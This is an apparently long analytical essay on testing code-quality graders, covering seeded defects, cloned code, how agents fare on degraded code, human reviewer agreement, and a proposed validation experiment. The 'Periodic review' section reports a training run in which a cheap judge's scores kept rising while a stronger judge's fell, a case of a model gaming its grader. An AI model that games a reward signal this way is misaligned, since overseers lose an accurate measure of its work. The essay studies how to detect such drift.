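Cognition's own model, SWE-2, fell from third of the eight models that Cognition compared on version 1.1 to sixth on version 2.0. This looks suspicious because Cognition also wrote the rubrics, but the more likely explanation is that version 2.0 is harder and separates strong models from weaker ones more clearly. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) explains that the company made SWE-2 by further training Kimi K3, whose score fell about as much. SWE-2 was 5.8 points ahead of Kimi K3 on the old version and 6.2 points ahead on the new one, so the gain from Cognition's training carried over.

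The comparison with Kimi K3 makes this result useful. A drop on new tasks doesn't by itself show that a model or a grader had learned the old ones, because the new tasks may be harder. A developer who tests a tuned grader on fresh references should therefore run the untuned version on them too.

### Periodic review

Regular checks by a better judge can show when a grader's scores have stopped tracking quality. Yang and colleagues used a cheap model to grade every answer during training. Every 20 steps, a stronger model that cost 20 times as much graded answers to a separate set of questions. In the medical run, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the cheap judge's score on the same answers kept rising to 72%.

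In that experiment the reviewer was a language model, which may miss the same defects as the model it checks. People are slower and more expensive, but they can notice defects that no criterion covers. The evidence for human review comes mostly from audits, not from experiments that compare graders with and without it. The audits also show that one round of checking isn't enough. OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 as a cleaned-up version of an earlier benchmark. By February 2026, according to OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026), a new analysis had found flawed tests and signs that models had seen tasks in training. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement, but has since counted many broken tasks in that benchmark too.

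In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) proposes that every leaderboard publish its audit results, its checks for leaked tasks and a second score on any cleaner subset. Makers of code-quality graders could do much the same. For a seeded-defect test, the cleaner subset would contain only the variants that blind reviewers had judged worse than the reference, even if a language-model filter had rejected them.

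## Does detecting seeded defects show that a grader will detect real quality loss?

Suppose a grader marks down 90% of degraded variants and only 5% of neutral ones, on reference implementations that its makers had never used before. A team then wants to run it on every change that AI agents make to its product, to find out whether the code is getting worse. The test result supports that use only if four things are true:

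1. The planted changes really make the code worse.
2. They resemble flaws that programmers and AI agents produce in ordinary work.
3. They include the kinds of flaw that cause most of the harm.
4. A grader that notices one defect in one program also notices many small flaws spread through a large repository.

If any of these fails, the score may lack construct validity, which is the degree to which a score measures what its users take it to measure. For instance, the grader might recognise little beyond textbook examples of bad code.

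### Is cloned code worse code?

Duplicated code is the easiest design defect to plant, but Kapser and Godfrey argue in *“Cloning Considered Harmful” Considered Harmful* that it is often not a defect, though most programmers would call it one without much thought. They describe eight patterns of cloning from large software systems and consider several of them reasonable. Linux developers, for example, copied a driver for one family of disk controllers to make a driver for Atari machines, then copied that one for Sun machines. A single shared driver would have meant retesting every change on old hardware. Apache developers copied the module that manages the web server's processes to try faster versions while most users stayed on the stable one.

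When copies must stay the same, Kapser and Godfrey expect a change to take about *n* times the effort for *n* copies, and they recommend removing direct copies where the language allows it. They say they had not formally validated their patterns. But the examples show that the harm depends on whether the copies will have to change together. An experimenter can account for this by recording, for each planted clone, the later change that it should make harder. For `tax_on`, that change is the correction of the rounding rule. If nobody can name a plausible change, the clone may not be a defect.

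Studies of real projects disagree about how much harm clones do. *Clones in Deep Learning Code* (2021) lists several that found cloned code more bug-prone and more expensive to maintain, one that found no link with bugs, and others that found cloned code more stable than other code. *Do Code Clones Matter?* (2017) attributes part of the disagreement to indirect measures. A researcher who only counts how often two copies change together can't tell a deliberate difference from a forgotten fix, because both look the same in the project's history. Telling them apart requires reading the code. The study did so and found many faults that developers had caused by changing one copy and not the other.

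To measure maintenance effort directly, Sjøberg and colleagues (2013) hired six professional developers to make the same changes to four functionally equivalent Java systems, and recorded the time spent on each file. After adjusting for file size and the number of changes, they found that none of the 12 code smells they examined was associated with extra effort. This agrees with SlopCodeBench's finding that the number of lines predicts later cost better than erosion does. However, adjusting for file size can hide part of the harm, since duplicated code is harmful partly because it makes files longer. Six developers are also too few to rule out a modest effect.

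### What happens when agents work on degraded code?

AI agents make it possible to repeat such an experiment hundreds of times. In *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, Trivedi and Schmitt (2026) built six pairs of repositories. The two repositories in each pair behave the same, but one breaks more of the rules checked by the code analyser SonarQube. Both authors work for SonarSource, which makes SonarQube. For three pairs, an agent degraded a clean repository by copying helpers into their callers, duplicating logic, adding dead code and merging modules, all typical seeded defects. For the other three, an agent cleaned up a messy repository. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, then did 33 programming tasks ten times on each version, without being told which version it was working on.

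The agent passed 91.3% of the hidden tests on clean code and 92.1% on messy code, so the defects didn't stop it from doing the work. They did make it slightly less efficient. On clean code, the agent used 7.1% fewer input tokens and returned to files it had already edited 34% less often. But in 11 of the 27 tasks that involved degraded regions, it used more input tokens on the clean version. In six control tasks, placed where the two versions were identical, it used 3.8% more input tokens on the clean version, which suggests how large a difference can arise by chance.

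For one of the three repositories that were deliberately degraded, the clean version used 29% fewer input tokens than the degraded version, and for the other two it used about 1% more. In the first repository, the degrading agent had increased cognitive complexity, a measure that penalises nested control flow, more than sixfold. In one of the others, the agent had also deleted thousands of lines of comments, which hid the effect of the defects by leaving less to read in the degraded version. After Trivedi and Schmitt evened out the comments, the clean version of that repository used 18% fewer tokens, or 13% fewer after allowing for the shorter files.

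Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, studied flaws that agents introduce naturally. They took sequences of three real changes from 50 Python projects. Agents made each later change twice, once on top of the developers' earlier work and once on top of their own. Across 1,996 pairs, the agents' success rate was 5.6 percentage points lower when they built on their own code.

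Nearly all of this disadvantage came from code that already failed earlier tests. When the agents' code passed those tests and hadn't already solved the next task, agents did 2.7 points better on it than on the developers' code, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 6.1. None of six properties of the earlier change, including its size and complexity, predicted that an agent would fail on its own code but succeed on the developers'. However, the projects were small, with a median of 1,744 lines, and three changes leave little time for bad design to cause problems.

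Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, found a disadvantage to building on agent-written code even when that code passed its tests. They removed the bodies of functions in real projects and had an agent rewrite them, keeping only versions that passed all the existing tests. An agent then worked on a follow-up issue, starting from either the agent's version or the original human one. In 12 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, its success rate was lower when it started from the agent's version, by up to 13.1 points.

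Static measures such as cyclomatic complexity did not explain which version caused trouble. Changes the first agent had made to input checking or error handling, such as returning an empty value where the original raised an error, were a better indicator. When it had made such a change, the odds that only the human version would lead to success were 1.83 times as high. Patel and colleagues could explain only a small part of the difference this way, but the finding is consistent with the result from Pan and colleagues. In both experiments, the clearest source of trouble was altered behaviour, which the existing tests had missed in one case and caught in the other. A seeded-defect test of design quality deliberately excludes such changes.

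Some evidence suggests that agents also handle well-designed code more safely. *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans* (2026) reports that language models asked to refactor programs broke them less often when the programs had high CodeHealth, a 1-to-10 score that the company CodeScene calculates from code smells. Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke fewer programs overall but showed the same trend. The study compared different programs, though, and those with low scores may also have been solving harder problems.

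Experiments with people are rarer. *Echoes of AI* (2025) collected 151 solutions, nearly all from professional developers, in a preregistered experiment that tested whether code written with AI assistants is easier or harder for others to extend by hand. It found no clear difference. But code written with an assistant isn't necessarily degraded, so the result provides little evidence about planted defects.

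A typical planted defect seems to make an agent do a few percent more work and seldom decides whether a task succeeds. The effect on people could be much larger, because a person can't reread a whole module in seconds. Until someone measures that effect, the label "worse" depends mostly on the judgement of the reviewers who compare each variant with its reference.

### Do planted defects resemble natural ones?

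Software testers have studied this question for bugs. *Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants* (2018) summarises the main results. An early comparison by Daran and Thévenod-Fosse found that mutants and real faults caused similar errors and failures. Andrews and colleagues (2005) compared how well test suites detect mutants, real faults and hand-planted faults, and found that the hand-planted faults could make a test suite look worse than it was. People trying to write convincing faults may therefore write unusually difficult ones, which is also a risk for hand-written design defects.

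Just and colleagues (2014) found that test suites that detect more mutants also tend to detect more real faults. Some real faults had no matching mutants, so they suggested new kinds of edit to cover them. Later work has been more doubtful about other kinds of program. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025) points out that researchers routinely use mutants in place of real faults in neural-network software, although nobody had systematically checked that the two behave alike. A real fault may also combine several changes, which most mutants do not.

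Even the favourable results don't carry over to design defects, for the same reason that the coupling effect doesn't. The research on mutants also used known real faults. Developers had fixed each one, so a researcher could run the tests before and after the fix and see whether the results changed. Developers rarely record that a design was bad, and when they improve it, no test changes from failing to passing. A grader's hit rate on natural design flaws is therefore harder to calculate than a test suite's hit rate on natural bugs.

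*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (OpenAI, 2024), an early attempt to train language models to review code, compared inserted and naturally occurring bugs. People inserted bugs into model-written programs, and OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT on the results. CriticGPT caught many more inserted bugs than human annotators did, although the annotators spent a median of 50 minutes on each task. For programs with naturally occurring bugs, people preferred model-written critiques to human ones in 63% of cases.

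The advantage on planted bugs carried over to natural ones, at least in direction, but the two figures measure different things. People can prefer a critique because it is longer or clearer, even if it finds no more bugs. The annotators also sometimes lacked the specialist knowledge a task required, which made them easier to beat. Two years later, the best review agents in CR-Bench-v2 still found only about a third of the real bugs in proposed changes.

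For design defects, an experimenter can at least choose kinds that occur often. *Investigating The Smells of LLM Generated Code* (2025) compared model-written programs with human-written ones and found the largest increases in incomplete code, inconsistent naming and redundancy. Design smells rose by 21% on average, but by only 2% for one model and 29% for another. Duplicated helpers and bad names are therefore realistic defects to plant in AI-written code. The proportions of these defects will change with each generation of models, so an experimenter should take them from recent code.

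### Which kinds of defect matter most?

A test could use only realistic defects and still leave out the ones that matter. Let $h_k$ be the grader's hit rate for defects of kind $k$, and let $w_k$ be the share of all harm in real code that comes from that kind. The share of harm that the grader detects is then

$$H = \sum_k w_k h_k.$$

A seeded-defect test estimates $h_k$ for the kinds it includes. It provides no information about $w_k$, which has to come from real projects. The following example shows how much this can matter:

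| Kind of defect | Hit rate | Share of variants in the test | Share of real harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningless names | 95% | 1/3 | 10% |
| Duplicated code | 90% | 1/3 | 20% |
| Hidden shared state | 40% | 1/3 | 30% |
| Changed error handling | 20% | none | 40% |

The average hit rate in the test would be 75%, but the grader would detect only about 48% of the real harm. The shares of harm are invented, but the last row is plausible given what Patel and colleagues found. An experimenter could cover that row with a separate group of variants that change error handling in ways the tests don't catch. Those variants would not preserve behaviour, so the experimenter should report their results separately from the results on design.

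Code smells checked by developers give some idea of how hit rates differ on natural flaws. In *Beyond Strict Rules*, Souza, Santana and colleagues (2026) asked 76 developers to inspect 268 possible smells from 30 Java projects, and tested whether four language models, including GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-R1, agreed with the developers. The models did well on large classes and long methods, which are easy to see, but had mixed results on feature envy and refused bequest, a smell in which a subclass ignores most of what it inherits. Combining the models' votes with those of two static analysis tools gave the best balance of hits and false alarms for five of the nine smells, but raised more false alarms on the complex ones.

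This pattern fits the evidence on planted defects, where visible flaws are also the easiest to detect. It would be reassuring if graders ranked the same on both. The comparison is limited, though, because the prompts told the models which smell to look for, whereas a general quality grader has to work that out itself. The candidates also came from a collection built with static analysis tools, so a flaw that no such tool can detect was unlikely to be included.

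Fixing every listed defect doesn't guarantee better code either. *REFINE* (Waseem, Ahmad and Abrahamsson, 2026) describes a refactoring tool unrelated to IBM's method of the same name. Three recent models used it to improve 450 Java files, and a static analyser then detected 68% to 73% fewer smells. Other measures, such as complexity and cohesion, didn't improve consistently, and some of the rewritten files had lost public methods or changed assertions. A grader that counted only smells would have reported a large improvement for all three models.

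*From Cosmetic to Structural* (Hagatulah, Borg and Söderberg, 2026) found a similar side effect when an agent had access to CodeHealth. The agent refactored 24,620 short programs twice, with and without the score. With the score, it made more structural changes, and the share of programs that still worked and had a higher CodeHealth was 21 to 26 percentage points higher. But the agent also introduced new problems with how functions depend on one another, and it broke the behaviour of badly degraded programs so often that access to the score did more harm than good for them. One of the authors works for CodeScene, and the study used CodeHealth both to guide the agent and to measure its success.

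### Can a grader detect many small flaws?

Seeded-defect tests usually plant one defect at a time, but real code often declines through dozens of changes, each of which would pass review. Suppose each change makes the code slightly worse and the grader's $d'$ for a single change is 0.2. If its threshold flags 5% of harmless changes, it flags only about 7% of harmful ones, so a team looking at individual changes would see almost no difference between the two.

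Comparing the current code with the version from 20 changes ago could reveal a decline that is hard to detect in any single change. If the evidence from the changes simply adds up, $d'$ for the whole set is 4, and the grader detects the decline about 99% of the time at the same false-alarm rate. But it may not add up, because the grader has to read both versions in full, and the 20 changes may include many good ones that alter the score for other reasons. In a large repository, a score measured as a share of the whole program, such as verbosity, may barely change.

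Some flaws also exist only in combination. If three developers each copy a rounding formula into a different file, each change may be sensible on its own, and blind reviewers could fairly judge it neutral. The duplication causes problems only when the rounding rule changes and all three copies need updating. A test that plants one defect at a time can't show whether a grader detects such flaws.

Trivedi and Schmitt's degraded repositories are a good starting point for a better test. In the largest, the degrading agent raised the number of SonarQube violations from 94 to 2,825 by working through the directories one after another and rerunning the tests each time. An experimenter could save a copy after each directory and find out when a grader's score starts to fall. The experimenter could also spread the same number of defects evenly across the repository in one series and concentrate them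 in a single module in another. A grader that reads only a sample of files should do about equally well on average in both, but its results would vary much more when the defects are in one module.

### How reliable are human judgements?

An alternative to seeding defects is to compare a grader's judgements with people's judgements of real code. This avoids artificial defects, but people disagree with each other, and their judgements often reflect things besides quality.

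For example, in a review that helped motivate FrontierCode, four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest assessed 296 AI-written patches for 95 tasks, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. They would have merged only about half of the AI patches that passed the tests, even after an adjustment for noise in their decisions. The adjustment was necessary because they accepted only 68% of the human-written patches that the projects had actually merged. Even a grader that correctly accepted all of those human-written patches would therefore disagree with the maintainers on about a third of them.

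The maintainers gave poor code quality as one reason for rejecting patches, but they also rejected patches that didn't fix the problem or that broke other code. Only the rejections for quality are relevant to testing a quality grader. The models had a single attempt, whereas a human developer would usually revise a patch after a review, so the result doesn't show how good the models' code could become with revision.

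Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Towards A Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation*, measured how much reviewers at Google disagreed about whether bug fixes were valid. When the reviewers judged independently, their Fleiss' kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) was only 0.307. Agreement improved significantly when they shared a rubric for each bug, drafted by a language model and corrected by a person. A language-model grader that used the corrected rubrics then agreed substantially with the human consensus on 115 patches for 48 bugs.

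The improvement is useful, but reviewers can agree and still be wrong. If a rubric leaves out a hidden dependency, all the reviewers who follow it may wrongly agree that a patch containing one is valid. The setting also favoured agreement. According to a 2025 version of the paper, six of its authors refined the rubrics and three authors then rated the patches. People who had no part in writing a rubric might interpret it less consistently. The raters also judged whether a patch was valid, which is closer to correctness than to maintainability.

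The preferences that Mittal and colleagues used are closer to ordinary use, because developers expressed them while doing their own work. Even after excluding judgments that changed with the order of the two versions, the best graders exceeded chance by only 18 percentage points on code completions, 17 on chat answers and 6 on code edits. The majority choice of human annotators matched the developer's on 25 of 30 completions, 21 of 30 chat answers and 20 of 30 edits.

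Mittal and colleagues also looked for the reasons and found that the graders gave less weight than developers did to explicit, clear code in completions and edits. In one example, two completions calculate how long a stock price has been rising. One states the starting case explicitly, and the other leaves it implicit in a loop. The developer chose the explicit version, while five of the eight graders that gave consistent answers chose the other. A seeded-defect test could check for the same weakness by removing explicit starting cases from good programs. If the graders that miss this defect also disagree most with developers about clarity, that would support using seeded defects.

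A developer's preference does not measure maintainability. The developer may choose a completion because it is shorter or looks familiar, and may never have to maintain it. High scores on established tests of language-model graders also did not reliably predict how well the graders matched these preferences, so results on other artificial tests may not transfer either.

### What planted defects add

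Unlike these human judgements, a seeded defect provides a known difference between two otherwise equal programs. When a grader disagrees with a maintainer, either may be wrong, but if it gives the same score to a program and to a copy with a helper pasted into ten places, and reviewers agree that the copy is worse, the grader is clearly wrong. The experimenter can also make the defect stronger or weaker, which is impossible with old pull requests.

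Artificial defects are most informative when a grader misses an obvious one. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that a grader is good enough to use. A good grader would detect a particular obvious defect 98% of the time, and a bad one 60% of the time. Detecting the defect raises the chance that the grader is good to about 62%, while missing it lowers the chance to about 5%. Even if no colleague would ever write such a defect, a grader that misses it in a short program is unlikely to find a subtler version in a large one.

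This argument needs an obvious defect that makes the code worse beyond reasonable doubt. A two-line clone doesn't qualify, because many reviewers wouldn't care about it. The argument also doesn't help a developer choose between two good graders, because both will catch every obvious defect. To choose between them, the developer needs to know whether the grader that scores higher on subtle planted defects also judges natural code better.

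### How to test the inference directly

An experiment could answer this by checking whether graders that do well on planted defects also predict the cost of later maintenance:

1. Choose about 30 graders, including static measures and several language models with different prompts. Measure each one's $d'$ separately for each kind of planted defect.
2. Collect 200 pairs of natural solutions. The two solutions in each pair do the same task and pass the same extensive tests, but different agents or people wrote them.
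3. Have each grader choose the more maintainable solution in every pair.
4. Have several agents make the same series of later changes to both solutions, and have people do so for a smaller sample. Record the failures, the tokens and the working hours.
5. For each grader, calculate how often it chose the solution that turned out to be cheaper to change. Then correlate this figure with its $d'$.

Pan and colleagues have shown how to run the same later task from two starting points, and the method of Patel and colleagues provides matched solutions to use as those starting points. The second step needs extensive tests because both experiments suggest that changes in behaviour would otherwise account for most of the difference in results. These tests should cover invalid input and error handling.

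The number of graders limits how precisely the correlation can be estimated. With 30 graders and a correlation of 0.5, the 95% interval runs from about 0.17 to 0.73. With only 12, it runs from −0.10 to 0.83, which is consistent with no relation. Adding more pairs of solutions makes each grader's figure more accurate, but it doesn't make up for having too few graders.

Noise in the measurements also weakens the correlation. If $r$ is the true correlation, and $a$ and $b$ are the reliabilities of the two measurements on a scale from 0 to 1, the experimenter can expect to observe about

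$$r\sqrt{ab}.$$

A true correlation of 0.7 would appear as 0.44 if the seeded-defect results had a reliability of 0.8 and the maintenance results had a reliability of 0.5. Maintenance costs are this noisy. When Trivedi and Schmitt repeated a task ten times on the same code, the most expensive run typically used about 2.5 times as many input tokens as the cheapest. Each agent should therefore repeat every later change several times.

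A positive correlation could also arise because stronger language models understand code better, which probably makes them better at both detecting planted defects and predicting maintenance cost. In that case, graders' scores on any difficult programming test might indicate equally well how accurately they predict maintenance cost. To rule this out, the experimenter should also test the graders on bug detection and check whether adding their scores on planted design defects makes the prediction more accurate. Comparing different prompts for the same model would also help, because it holds the model's underlying ability constant.

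Code length needs similar care, because a grader that always chooses the shorter solution may do surprisingly well. The experimenter should include this grader among the 30 and report how the others perform on pairs of nearly equal length.

Separate results for each kind of defect would be the most useful. If a grader's success at detecting hidden shared state predicted maintenance effort, but its success at detecting meaningless names did not, test makers could stop seeding meaningless names. The results might also depend on whether agents or people maintain the code, since an agent can search a repository for ten copies of a formula in seconds, while a developer might stop after finding eight.
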